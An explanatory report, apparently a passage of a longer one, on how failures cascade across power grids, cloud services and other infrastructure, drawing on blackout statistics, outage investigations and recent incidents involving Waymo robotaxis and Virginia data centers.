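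Researchers disagree about these values, and the disagreement matters most near 1. If α is 1 or less, a pure power law has no finite mean, so the average loss in a record keeps growing as the record gets longer. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that values below 1 come from fitting the curve to all blackouts, including small ones that do not follow it. Methods that use only the largest events indicate a finite mean, but they have fewer events to work with. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) tested whether European failures fit a power law and cautions that its short records may have affected the answer. Over a limited range, a lognormal curve can look much like a power law, although its tail eventually falls faster.

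Settling the dispute would not make the worst case much easier to estimate. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied five American power distribution utilities and found values of α between 0.73 and 1.47. At one utility, the costliest tenth of events ranged from $1.05 to $5,063 per customer served. They extended each utility's record to a month-long total blackout, first with a power law and then with a lognormal curve. With either curve, at four of the five utilities, estimating the average cost of a large event would take at least a hundred times as many events as estimating the average logarithm of that cost equally well. They conclude that there is no typical large event.

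A second study by the same pair, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026), covers six years at a utility in the northeastern United States. It counts 558 events with ten or more outages, the largest of which had 1,540. The only upper limit on event size is a blackout of the entire system, which Ahmad and Dobson roughly estimate would have 5,000 outages. If their fitted curve (with an α of 1.3) holds up to that limit, an event at least as large as the record should occur about once in ten years, and one at least twice as large about once in 40.

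Heavy tails don't prove that failures cascaded, though. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* proposes that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes follow a power law. When a grid splits up, the number of people who lose power depends mostly on the largest city in the failed part. Storms are another possible explanation, since one storm can break hundreds of lines without any of them affecting the others.

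Ahmad and Dobson also separated their events by main cause. The value of α was 0.5 for weather (from only 29 events), 1.0 for trees and 2.5 for everything else. A tenfold increase in size therefore makes a weather event about three times as rare, but an event from the remaining causes about 300 times as rare. An accidental software fault belongs with the remaining causes, which supports the claim that it will stay small. However, that category would be a poor guide to a faulty update that reached hundreds of substations at once, because the update, like a storm, would do damage in many places without having to spread.

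### Cascades between sectors

Data on line outages and blackout sizes don't show whether a power failure stops trains or closes hospitals. To study that, researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organization TNO used a database of serious infrastructure disruptions around the world, updated daily from media reports. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) drew on more than 2,375 incidents. By the time of a longer version, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010), the database had grown to over 4,500 incidents, up to June 2009.

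*The state and the threat of cascading failure across critical infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) reports that cascades are "not rare," contrary to what many experts had assumed. But the cascades followed a small number of one-way paths around two sectors, energy and telecommunications, and most stopped quickly. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) summarizes evidence that cascades rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps from where they began. Luiijf and colleagues found hardly any media reports of two-way loops, in which a failure comes back to the sector that started it.

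These findings fit poorly with the view that a failure in any sector can bring down any other. If that view were right, thousands of disruptions should include long chains of failures starting in almost any sector, as people had expected from dependency diagrams, which often show arrows between every pair of sectors. The near absence of loops matters even more, because a one-way dependency cannot make failures grow without limit between two systems that are each stable alone. Journalists also have good reason to report spectacular chains of failures, so if long chains had been common, the news should have overcounted them.

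This evidence favors many ordinary claims that an AI deployment has a limited worst case. A company that uses AI to schedule garbage trucks can reasonably concentrate on whether the software affects power or communications, and expect most other failures to go no further than its direct customers. It doesn't have to refute every imaginable path to a national blackout. Van Eeten and colleagues also concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure.

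### What news reports miss

Media reports are better evidence about which sectors start cascades than about how rare loops are. Reporters can see that a blackout has stopped the trains, but they are less likely to learn that it also cut off engineers' phones and so delayed the return of power by two hours. A loop between electricity and telecommunications would often look like this.

In 2004, a burst pipe flooded a major telephone facility in Rome, causing a telecommunications failure that Stergiopoulos and colleagues use as an example. The airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and the local power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. If a power line had also failed during those hours, the distributor would have had trouble seeing or correcting the fault. A database of disruptions would normally record such a weakness only if the second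 failure happened.

The same incident shows that a short cascade can spread widely, since every service on the list was a single step from the flooded facility. The number of steps measures a cascade's depth, but the harm also depends on how many services rely on the first one to fail. Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks estimate in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* that cascades multiply the risk of losing services in storms and floods by five. This figure describes risk rather than reported incidents, and it doesn't contradict the Dutch findings, because cascades of one or two steps could account for most of the harm.

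Common causes could distort the database in either direction. If a storm knocks out both power and phones, a report may attribute the phone failure to the blackout, adding a cascade that never happened. But if two companies have outages on the same day because they bought the same defective component, news reports may present the outages as unrelated.

Even 4,500 disruptions are a small sample for studying extremes. If some kind of cascade never appeared among them, its absence would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,500 disruptions. The next 4,500 disruptions would have an even chance of including one larger than any so far, even if conditions stayed the same. With a heavy-tailed distribution of sizes, that disruption could be much larger.

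The data end in 2009, before most companies moved their computing to the cloud. Allianz Commercial (2026), an insurer with a commercial interest in such warnings, warns of a "monopoly risk" as a small number of providers come to run critical digital infrastructure. Even with this concentration, the Dutch result could still hold, with cascades starting in a few places and stopping after a step or two. But they could do more damage, because each of those places would support far more of the economy than in 2009.

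Newer data could test this, but the best candidate covers only climate-related disruptions. *Developing an impact database of climate-related damage to critical infrastructure* (Buch, Kreibich and Cominola, 2026) describes a prototype that uses language models to extract disruptions and their knock-on effects from news articles and scientific papers. Buch and colleagues built it because free and consistent data on infrastructure disruptions hardly exist. It covers two decades of floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires in Europe, so it cannot be used to measure how far a software fault spreads.

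The 2009 evidence is therefore most reassuring for an AI system that works outside energy and telecommunications and that few other services rely on. An AI system that helps run a power grid works in a sector where the recorded cascades tended to start. A large AI service that hospitals, banks and shipping companies all use through one cloud provider may now be another common starting point, although no such service existed when the researchers collected their data.

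## Blackouts and software outages that crossed system boundaries

Outage records rarely show why one failure led to another, but investigators of a single event can often work it out from logs, recordings and witnesses. Investigators or operators have documented three blackouts and two software outages in detail. In each, a failure spread past a limit that engineers had expected to contain it.

| Event | First fault | Limit expected to hold | Pattern |
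|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Alarm software stalled, then a power line touched a tree | The grid could survive the loss of any one line | Cascade |
| Italy, September 2003 | A Swiss power line touched a tree | The same rule, then Italy's ability to run alone | Cascade |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | No single fault | Voltage control | Cascade |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty software update | Automatic checks before release | Common-cause failure |
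| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Two copies of a program changed one record in the wrong order | Redundant copies of the program | Cascade inside Amazon, common-cause failure among its customers |

### Silent alarms in Ohio

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators relied on software to sound an alarm when a line failed or exceeded a limit. At 2:14 p.m., according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program stalled. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighboring companies, but it could not alert anyone that the alarms had stopped. Because no alarms sounded, the operators assumed the grid was fine.

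When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08, saw that all the expected programs were running, and thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

The Task Force calculated that the grid itself was still secure at 3:05 and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses, including that of a major line, Harding-Chamberlin. That line then touched a tree and failed, and the N-1 rule worked as intended, since the loss overloaded nothing else. But the rule also required operators to act within 30 minutes to prepare the grid for another loss, and they didn't know the line had failed.

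A second major line hit a tree 27 minutes later, so operators could have known about the first loss, followed the rule and still been too late. A third line failed nine minutes after that. All three lines were within their emergency ratings but failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall beneath them. This shared flaw made several losses in one afternoon much more likely than the rule allows for.

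The regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid could also have caught the problem, but one of its monitoring programs was not producing results because it lacked information about a failed line elsewhere, and another was using out-of-date data. Neighboring companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't believe them until 3:42.

By then power was shifting onto smaller lines, which sagged and failed one after another. At 4:05 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected even though it hadn't touched anything, because its relay treated heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts (MW) of customers around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about 22% of the area's demand, but only 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic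 system for cutting off customers, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

Relays then both spread the blackout and stopped it. Many reacted to overloads as if they were short circuits, which made the cascade faster and wider. But when the power surges reached certain long lines in Pennsylvania, relays quickly disconnected the lines, separating the failing areas from the rest of the grid. Nobody had planned that boundary, which depended on the length of the lines, the relay settings and the voltages that afternoon. The Task Force concluded that special equipment designed to split the grid would not have worked.

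The alarm software could not operate any switches, so it was nominally as limited as an advice-only AI system. It caused harm by failing silently, because the operators depended on it and could not tell whether the alarm had failed or there was nothing to report.

### Italy's blackout and the communications story

Six weeks later, a tree also started the blackout of Italy. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, described the sequence in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 3:01 a.m. a heavily loaded Swiss line touched a tree and disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked the attempt because the phase angle between the two ends was 42 degrees, above its limit of 30. A neighboring line was now carrying about 110% of its rating, which it could do safely for about 15 minutes.

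Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordinator phoned the control center in Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. Italy had done so by 3:21, but it was not enough. At 3:25 the overloaded line also sagged into a tree, and 12 seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of Europe.

Investigators disagreed about whether the grid had satisfied the N-1 rule. UCTE concluded that it had, because Italy could have switched off pumps that were using about 3,500 MW to refill reservoirs. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, rejected this in their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (2004), because the rule required the operators to agree on such help in advance and the Swiss companies had produced no evidence of an agreement. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed Italy's slow response and argued that the faults UCTE named had triggered the blackout but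 not caused it.

None of these investigators was disinterested, since UCTE's committee included the grid operators involved, and the regulators and SFOE represented countries with a stake in the answer. But the regulators have the better argument about the rule, because UCTE itself found only an informal practice of switching off the pumps. The limit depended on another company's help, and nobody requested the right help in time. The Swiss operator was supposed to ask for the pumps to be switched off, according to its own checklist, but it asked for 300 MW instead.

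Italy's second limit was automatic load shedding, which was supposed to keep the country running as an island if it lost its connections. This had worked in May 1993, when most of the country separated with a shortfall of 4,100 MW. In 2003 the shortfall was about 6,650 MW. Automatic equipment disconnected about 10,900 MW of pumps and customers, more than enough to cover the lost imports, but generators supplying another 7,500 MW shut down. The remaining generators and customers' equipment adjusted by about 1,400 MW, but Italy was still short by at least 1,900 MW. The frequency kept falling, and the country went dark two and a half minutes after it separated.

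*The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) discusses faults in the automatic load shedding, while UCTE considers that it worked properly. Judging by the figures, the load-shedding plan could probably cover the lost imports but not the loss of so many generators as well. UCTE attributes the generator losses mainly to a collapse in voltage as Italy separated from the European grid. Voltage had not collapsed when Italy separated in 1993, so that success was poor evidence that the next separation would succeed.

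Network scientists often explain this blackout differently, saying that failed power stations shut down communication servers, which shut down more power stations, and so on. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review with the same title as Buldyrev and colleagues' original paper, attributes the blackout to this coupling and illustrates it with a map from the original paper of failures spreading across Italy. But the map shows simulated failures rather than those that occurred that night. It comes from a run of the percolation model, which assumes that each server depends on the nearest power station.

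The official UCTE investigation does not support this account. It explains the whole collapse by overloaded lines, falling voltage and generators that shut down, without needing a communication failure at any step. Communication problems came three hours later. From 6:31 a.m. to 1:17 p.m., the control center in Rome received no data from the Florence area and northern Rome because a telecommunications network was down. Data from Naples and Palermo also stopped at 8:50 a.m. Engineers had to send crews to substations and instruct them by telephone.

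UCTE judged that the first of these communication failures had little effect on how long restoration took, but that the later ones complicated work in the south. The blackout probably caused the failures, although UCTE does not say so, and they made power harder to restore. This slow feedback loop, of a kind that news-based outage databases tend to miss, did not spread the collapse. The percolation model's mathematics is still valid, but this blackout, the event researchers most often cite to motivate it, is not an example of it.

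Generators elsewhere in Europe reduced their output, and the blackout did not spread beyond Italy. Operators then restored the country from north to south, using power from its neighbors over the same connections that had failed. Operators in Sicily tried several times to restart the island's grid on their own but failed, and had to wait for power from the mainland.

### Too much voltage in Spain and Portugal

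On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E (2026), UCTE's successor, published the final report of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected grid operators. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections.

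In Ohio and Italy the voltage fell, but in Spain it rose too high. Generators help control voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Disconnecting protects a generator from high voltage, but if it was absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and can push the next generator past its limit.

Digital Substation, an engineering outlet, reports that the first generators disconnected at 12:32 p.m. and that the cascade took about 90 seconds. Power Peak Digest, summarizing the panel's earlier factual report, puts the sudden loss of wind and solar generation at more than 2,500 MW. That is about a tenth of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain eventually lost. High voltage probably sped up the cascade because it reached many plants at once and some would have disconnected whatever their neighbors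 did.

Grid operators may not have been able to see small rooftop solar systems disconnecting. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, data from manufacturers showed that many small solar installations disconnected because of high voltage, and that such systems are sensitive to it even when the main grid is within its limits. If this secondhand account is right, an operator could have seen normal readings on every major line while small solar systems were already disconnecting.

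Load shedding, which could have prevented the Ohio blackout, was a poor remedy here. It is designed for a shortage of generation, and the problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers leaves power lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage further. Load shedding operated once the frequency began to fall but did not prevent the collapse. In 2004 UCTE had already said that engineers needed to check whether Italy could shed more load without exceeding its upper voltage limits.

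The lines to France disconnected automatically, and the blackout did not spread further. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of southwest France. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The computers that crashed on July 19, 2024, all ran security software from CrowdStrike and had received the same faulty update. They did not infect or overload one another. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the update contained a rule that checked 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. When the software looked for the missing piece, it read memory that it should not have. Because the software ran at the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

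CrowdStrike's program for checking updates before release was also designed for 21 inputs. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them read the 21st input. Many customers had set their systems to stay a version or two behind so that others would find any bugs first, but that setting covered only the main software, and this kind of update went to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over the next five days.

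A second server with the same software didn't help, because it crashed too. Macs and Linux machines that ran CrowdStrike's software kept working because the faulty update was only for Windows. The update crashed computers directly, whereas the flight cancellations were short cascades, in which an airline cancelled flights because something it depended on had failed.

### Amazon's missing address

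Many companies rent computing from Amazon Web Services. On the night of October 19, 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Programs find the database by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Amazon's summary of the event explains how that address disappeared.

Three copies of a program, running in separate locations, kept the directory entry up to date. One copy checked that it had a newer set of addresses than the one in use, but then ran unusually slowly. Before it finished, a second copy installed an even newer set. The slow copy then overwrote that set with its older one. The second copy deleted the older set in a routine cleanup, which left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

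Amazon had three copies so that one could stop without harming the database, but a copy that finished late could undo the work of the others. This error could not have happened with a single copy.

Engineers restored the database's address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that starts new virtual servers used the database to keep track of Amazon's physical machines, and many of its records expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system had so many records to renew that its attempts timed out. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system until it caught up.

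New servers then started before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks marked some of them as faulty and removed working capacity, which worsened the outage until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Amazon later said it would limit how much capacity these checks could remove at once.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed up throughout, like the substations in Korkali and colleagues' non-ideal smart grid, which keep supplying power when they lose contact with the control center. Amazon also divides its cloud into regions to contain failures, and this mostly worked, although some services elsewhere relied on the Virginia region. The banks, games and messaging apps that went down together suffered a common-cause failure because they shared a supplier.

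### Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built.

Perrow argues that small failures happen in every system, and that if a system is both *complex* and *tightly coupled*, some combination of them will eventually defeat its safeguards before anyone understands what is going on. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see. It is tightly coupled if each step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few substitutes.

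Adding safeguards may not help, since they are also parts that can interact. Perrow doesn't think better management can solve the problem either. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to use their own judgment, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organization can't fully have both.

Amazon's outage fits this argument best. Each program did what it was designed to do, but the redundancy caused the error, and another safeguard later removed working servers. The blackout in Spain and Portugal also fits reasonably well. According to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), the final report called it a "perfect storm of multiple factors." In Ohio, two monitoring systems at different organizations failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons.

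CrowdStrike's failure is a poor example of what Perrow called a normal accident. He distinguished accidents that arise from unexpected interactions from those in which one part fails and the rest follows predictably. A mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs belongs to the second kind. CrowdStrike would probably have found the error if it had sent the update to a few thousand computers first.

The investigators of the 2003 blackouts also did not think them inevitable. The Task Force wrote that the North American blackout could have been prevented, and UCTE found that the failings in Italy involved known principles and available tools. Keeping trees clear of power lines, for instance, is well understood. Perrow could reply that if trees had not caused the blackouts, something else eventually would have, a claim that no investigation of a single accident could disprove.

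The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed several blackouts and found that in each one, a trivial first event, such as contact with a tree, had combined with other problems. A grid that follows the N-1 rule can survive any single loss, so only a combination of losses can black it out. The finding is therefore expected and gives little support to Perrow's theory.

### The reply from reliability researchers

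Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers asked why some organizations with dangerous technology had so few accidents. They called them *high-reliability organizations* and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. These organizations trained constantly, investigated small errors and had people check each other's work. On a carrier, authority followed the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency it passed to whoever knew most about the problem. If that works, an organization can have both central control and local judgment, which Perrow thought impossible.

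FirstEnergy did the opposite. Its alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that the failure on August 14 did not surprise him. The computer staff knew the servers were down but did not tell the operators. On this view, Ohio is an example of what happens when an organization tolerates small failures, and is little evidence of what a better one could have achieved. But the researchers had chosen organizations with good records, so their studies could not show how often the same practices fail elsewhere.

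Both theories expect trouble when many competing companies run a system that one organization used to control. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, de Bruijne and van Eeten examined two such cases and did not find the predicted decline. One was California's grid operator during the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Its reserves fell to 1.5% on 125 days, but it had rolling blackouts on only eight days, totaling 27 hours. The power withheld during those blackouts would have supplied the state's homes for at most an hour.

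Between 1996 and 2001, the Dutch mobile network KPN Mobile grew to seven times as many customers and six times as many services, while the number of incidents that affected customers rose by only half.

de Bruijne and van Eeten credit the people in the control rooms. With less reliable plans and information than before, operators improvised, made informal deals with other companies and learned when not to follow procedure. Private companies that avoided responsibility for the whole system in advance accepted it once a failure was close. The researchers drew on more than 130 interviews and long observation of control rooms, which makes their description of how operators worked convincing.

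Their claim of high reliability is weaker. California's lines were overloaded more often than before, and they estimate that the crisis cost society $60 billion to $70 billion even though the power mostly stayed on. They concede that some would call this operating close to failure with some luck, and two organizations are too few to rule that out.

The five events suggest when improvisation works. Amazon's engineers had hours, could see their systems and controlled them directly, and they worked out a recovery without a procedure. In the final cascade in Spain, people had about 90 seconds. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first major line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star, but they did not know they needed to use it. In Italy, 24 minutes passed between the two Swiss failures, and informal cooperation was part of the problem, because the help Switzerland counted on depended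 on the wording of one phone call. The two companies still disagree about what was said, and neither gave investigators a recording.

An organization that relies on its operators to contain an AI system's mistakes needs evidence that those operators will notice a failure, have time to act and control the equipment involved. A good safety record is not enough evidence, because past failures may have been slower or easier to see.

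### Paths without odds

A single case report is enough to refute a claim that a small fault cannot lead to a large failure by a particular path. The Ohio case showed that software which only gives information can contribute to a blackout.

Investigation reports cannot show how often a fault spreads into a large blackout, because investigators rarely write long reports about faults that had no serious consequences. The two Swiss lines that failed before Italy's 2003 blackout had also failed together in September 2000, and Italy did not black out. In 1993, most of Italy's grid separated from the rest of Europe's and survived. These earlier events are known partly because people looked for them after the blackout, so dividing one blackout by three incidents would not give a meaningful rate. The outage statistics are better for estimating that rate because they include small events as well as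 large ones.

Claims about what would have prevented an accident also need care. The estimate that cutting 1,500 MW of demand in Ohio would have prevented the blackout comes from a model of the grid. It assumes that someone would have recognized the danger and cut off the right customers in time. The estimate shows that a remedy was physically available, but not how likely a better-prepared utility would have been to use it.

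FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before. Estimating how dangerous such a failure is would require knowing how many times the alarms had stalled on days when no line touched a tree.

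## What happened when AI deployments failed in connected systems

The blackouts and outages described so far involved ordinary software. AI deployments have since failed too, on a much smaller scale. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI increasingly helps to run power, transport and communications, and also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. The documented failures have spread in both directions. In San Francisco, a power cut disrupted a fleet of driverless cars, which then blocked streets. In Virginia, data centers of the kind that house AI disturbed the power grid.

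### Driverless cars in a San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity. Alphabet's Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

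Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from its remote support team that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses, and the waiting cars worsened the congestion. When city officials urged residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

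### One support team for a whole fleet

When a single car stops to contact the support team on an ordinary day, it is a sensible precaution that delays a passenger by perhaps a minute. The stops became a traffic problem because all the cars relied on the same team, and the power cut made many of them contact it at once.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the number of people answering them, so the figures here are invented. Suppose ten people each need a minute to answer a request, and each car in the dark part of the city sends one after every 20 minutes of driving.

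| Cars in the dark area | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | about 5 | about 1 minute |
| 250 | 12.5 | about 50 | about 5 minutes |
| 500 | 25 | about 300 | about 30 minutes |

The team can answer ten requests a minute, which is as many as 200 moving cars send. With 500 cars in the area, the queue grows until only 200 are moving and the other 300 are stopped in the street. That is 60 times as many stopped cars as with 100 cars in the area, when five are stopped.

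Waymo writes that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, and that it was adapting the procedure to its current scale. This is what we would expect if the fleet had outgrown the team's capacity to handle an outage of this size. Outages affecting only 100 cars would not have revealed the problem.

The problem is worse on real streets than the table suggests, because stopped cars can block each other. Some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the support team handles each car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. That could have slowed communication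 between cars and staff, although Waymo doesn't mention it in its account.

The event began as a common-cause failure and became a cascade, neither of which required a network connection between the cars and the power grid. The fire left hundreds of traffic signals dark at once, so cars that would normally have requested help at different times sent their requests together. The requests overloaded the team, and its late answers delayed the cars and everyone behind them.

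It is unclear how much of the gridlock the cars caused. Waymo mainly blames the size of the outage and the number of traffic signals that went dark. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible, since losing hundreds of signals would jam a large city even without robotaxis. Axios raises the more serious possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles during an earthquake or fire.

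### What changed afterwards

Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented example, if each car drove for 40 minutes between requests instead of 20, the team could keep 400 of the area's 500 cars moving instead of 200, leaving 100 stopped instead of 300. Fewer requests also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions, and Waymo had introduced those checks as a precaution.

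California adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Emergency officials can now electronically ask a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set new standards for remote operations staff. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had put a first version out for comment in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, so the rules were not a response to the power cut. They treat a fleet as one system, which the confirmation procedure did not, but a car boxed in by other stopped cars still can't leave an area within two minutes.

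Waymo's next major restriction came on November 11, 2026, when the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. In the days before, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and another had appeared to try to get around a "traffic break", in which highway patrol officers hold back the cars behind them. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which evidently did not solve the problem.

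The DMV's order covers only California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Three cars entering the same closure looks more like a common-cause failure, because if one car misreads a road layout, the next one running the same software is likely to misread it too. These incidents involved no cascade or overloaded support team. The direct danger was limited to the workers and drivers at one site, and no other system relied on those cars. Waymo could also withdraw from freeways without stopping its whole service.

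### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

Virginia lost about 3,800 megawatts (MW) of data center load on July 22, 2026, two years after a similar but smaller loss. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the earlier event from recordings.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the resulting fault within a twentieth of a second. Many faults on power lines are brief, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, three times at each end. The arrester was still broken, so each attempt caused another fault. The first attempts at the two ends were simultaneous and counted as one. In total, there were six faults in 82 seconds, and each briefly reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

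In the most common designs, a data center switches to its batteries during a voltage dip and returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also count the dips, and after a certain number, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centers, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

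Both automatic rules are reasonable. Reconnecting a line quickly spares customers a long outage after a passing fault, and a data center has good reason to disconnect from a supply that has failed three times in a minute. The harm came from the combination of the two, which neither owner could have found by testing its own equipment. If the line's controls had made only the first, simultaneous attempt to reconnect, the data centers would have counted two dips, and those with the typical setting would have stayed connected. NERC now advises utilities to consider such customers when they configure automatic reconnection.

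The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The rise was small partly because generators throughout the eastern grid share one frequency, so all of them help absorb a local loss of demand. Voltage, which varies more locally, rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support the voltage. NERC concluded that neither change threatened the grid.

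No AI system made a decision in this event. NERC's category of "computational load" includes AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centers, and its review doesn't give AI's share of the lost demand. Whatever the servers were running, the event is evidence about the power equipment that AI deployments rely on, and about what can happen when many sites with similar equipment are close together.

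### Larger losses, and some that stayed small

Data centers in the same part of Virginia dropped off the grid again on February 17, 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while Utility Dive reports a NERC figure of 1,800 MW for what is probably the same event. A separate event that month removed 428 MW. In 2025, two such losses exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association.

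Texas has had milder problems. Texas RE, which monitors the state grid's reliability, described them as "faint signals" during 2025, though it still considers large computing loads an important emerging risk. At a NERC conference in February 2026, Patrick Gravois of the Texas grid operator ERCOT listed events since 2023 in which large customers dropped off the grid after a fault. Three of them involved a single industrial site with electronically controlled motors. NERC has also reviewed similar behavior at cryptocurrency mines. Sensitivity to voltage dips is therefore a general feature of modern power electronics and is not specific to AI.

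A large grid can lose a single site without much effect. In Virginia, the event probably became regional more because the sites were concentrated and shared settings than because of anything the computers were doing at the time.

PJM's description of the July 2026 event became more alarming over the following months. In August, PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. In September, according to PJM's record, one of its executives told a planning committee that this type of operation was "unsustainable." By November, when PJM was asking federal regulators for new rules, it wrote that the transfers had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid."

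The statements are compatible, because an event can end well and still show that the margin for error is small. But PJM had a reason to stress the danger once it was seeking new powers, and the August account is the better guide to what happened that morning.

The growth in demand is a stronger argument for acting. PJM says it serves around 10,000 MW of large computing loads and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. The July event removed somewhat less than 40% of the present total. If the same share were lost from a total of 40,000 MW in 2030, the loss would be about 15,000 MW, ten times that of July 2024. This calculation assumes that the new sites will have the same settings and be exposed to the same fault, so it is not a forecast, but nothing about the earlier events rules it out.

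### From recommendations to requirements

Regulators have settled on *ride-through* as the remedy, meaning that a site stays connected during a brief disturbance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, pointed out that wind and solar plants also used to disconnect too readily, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

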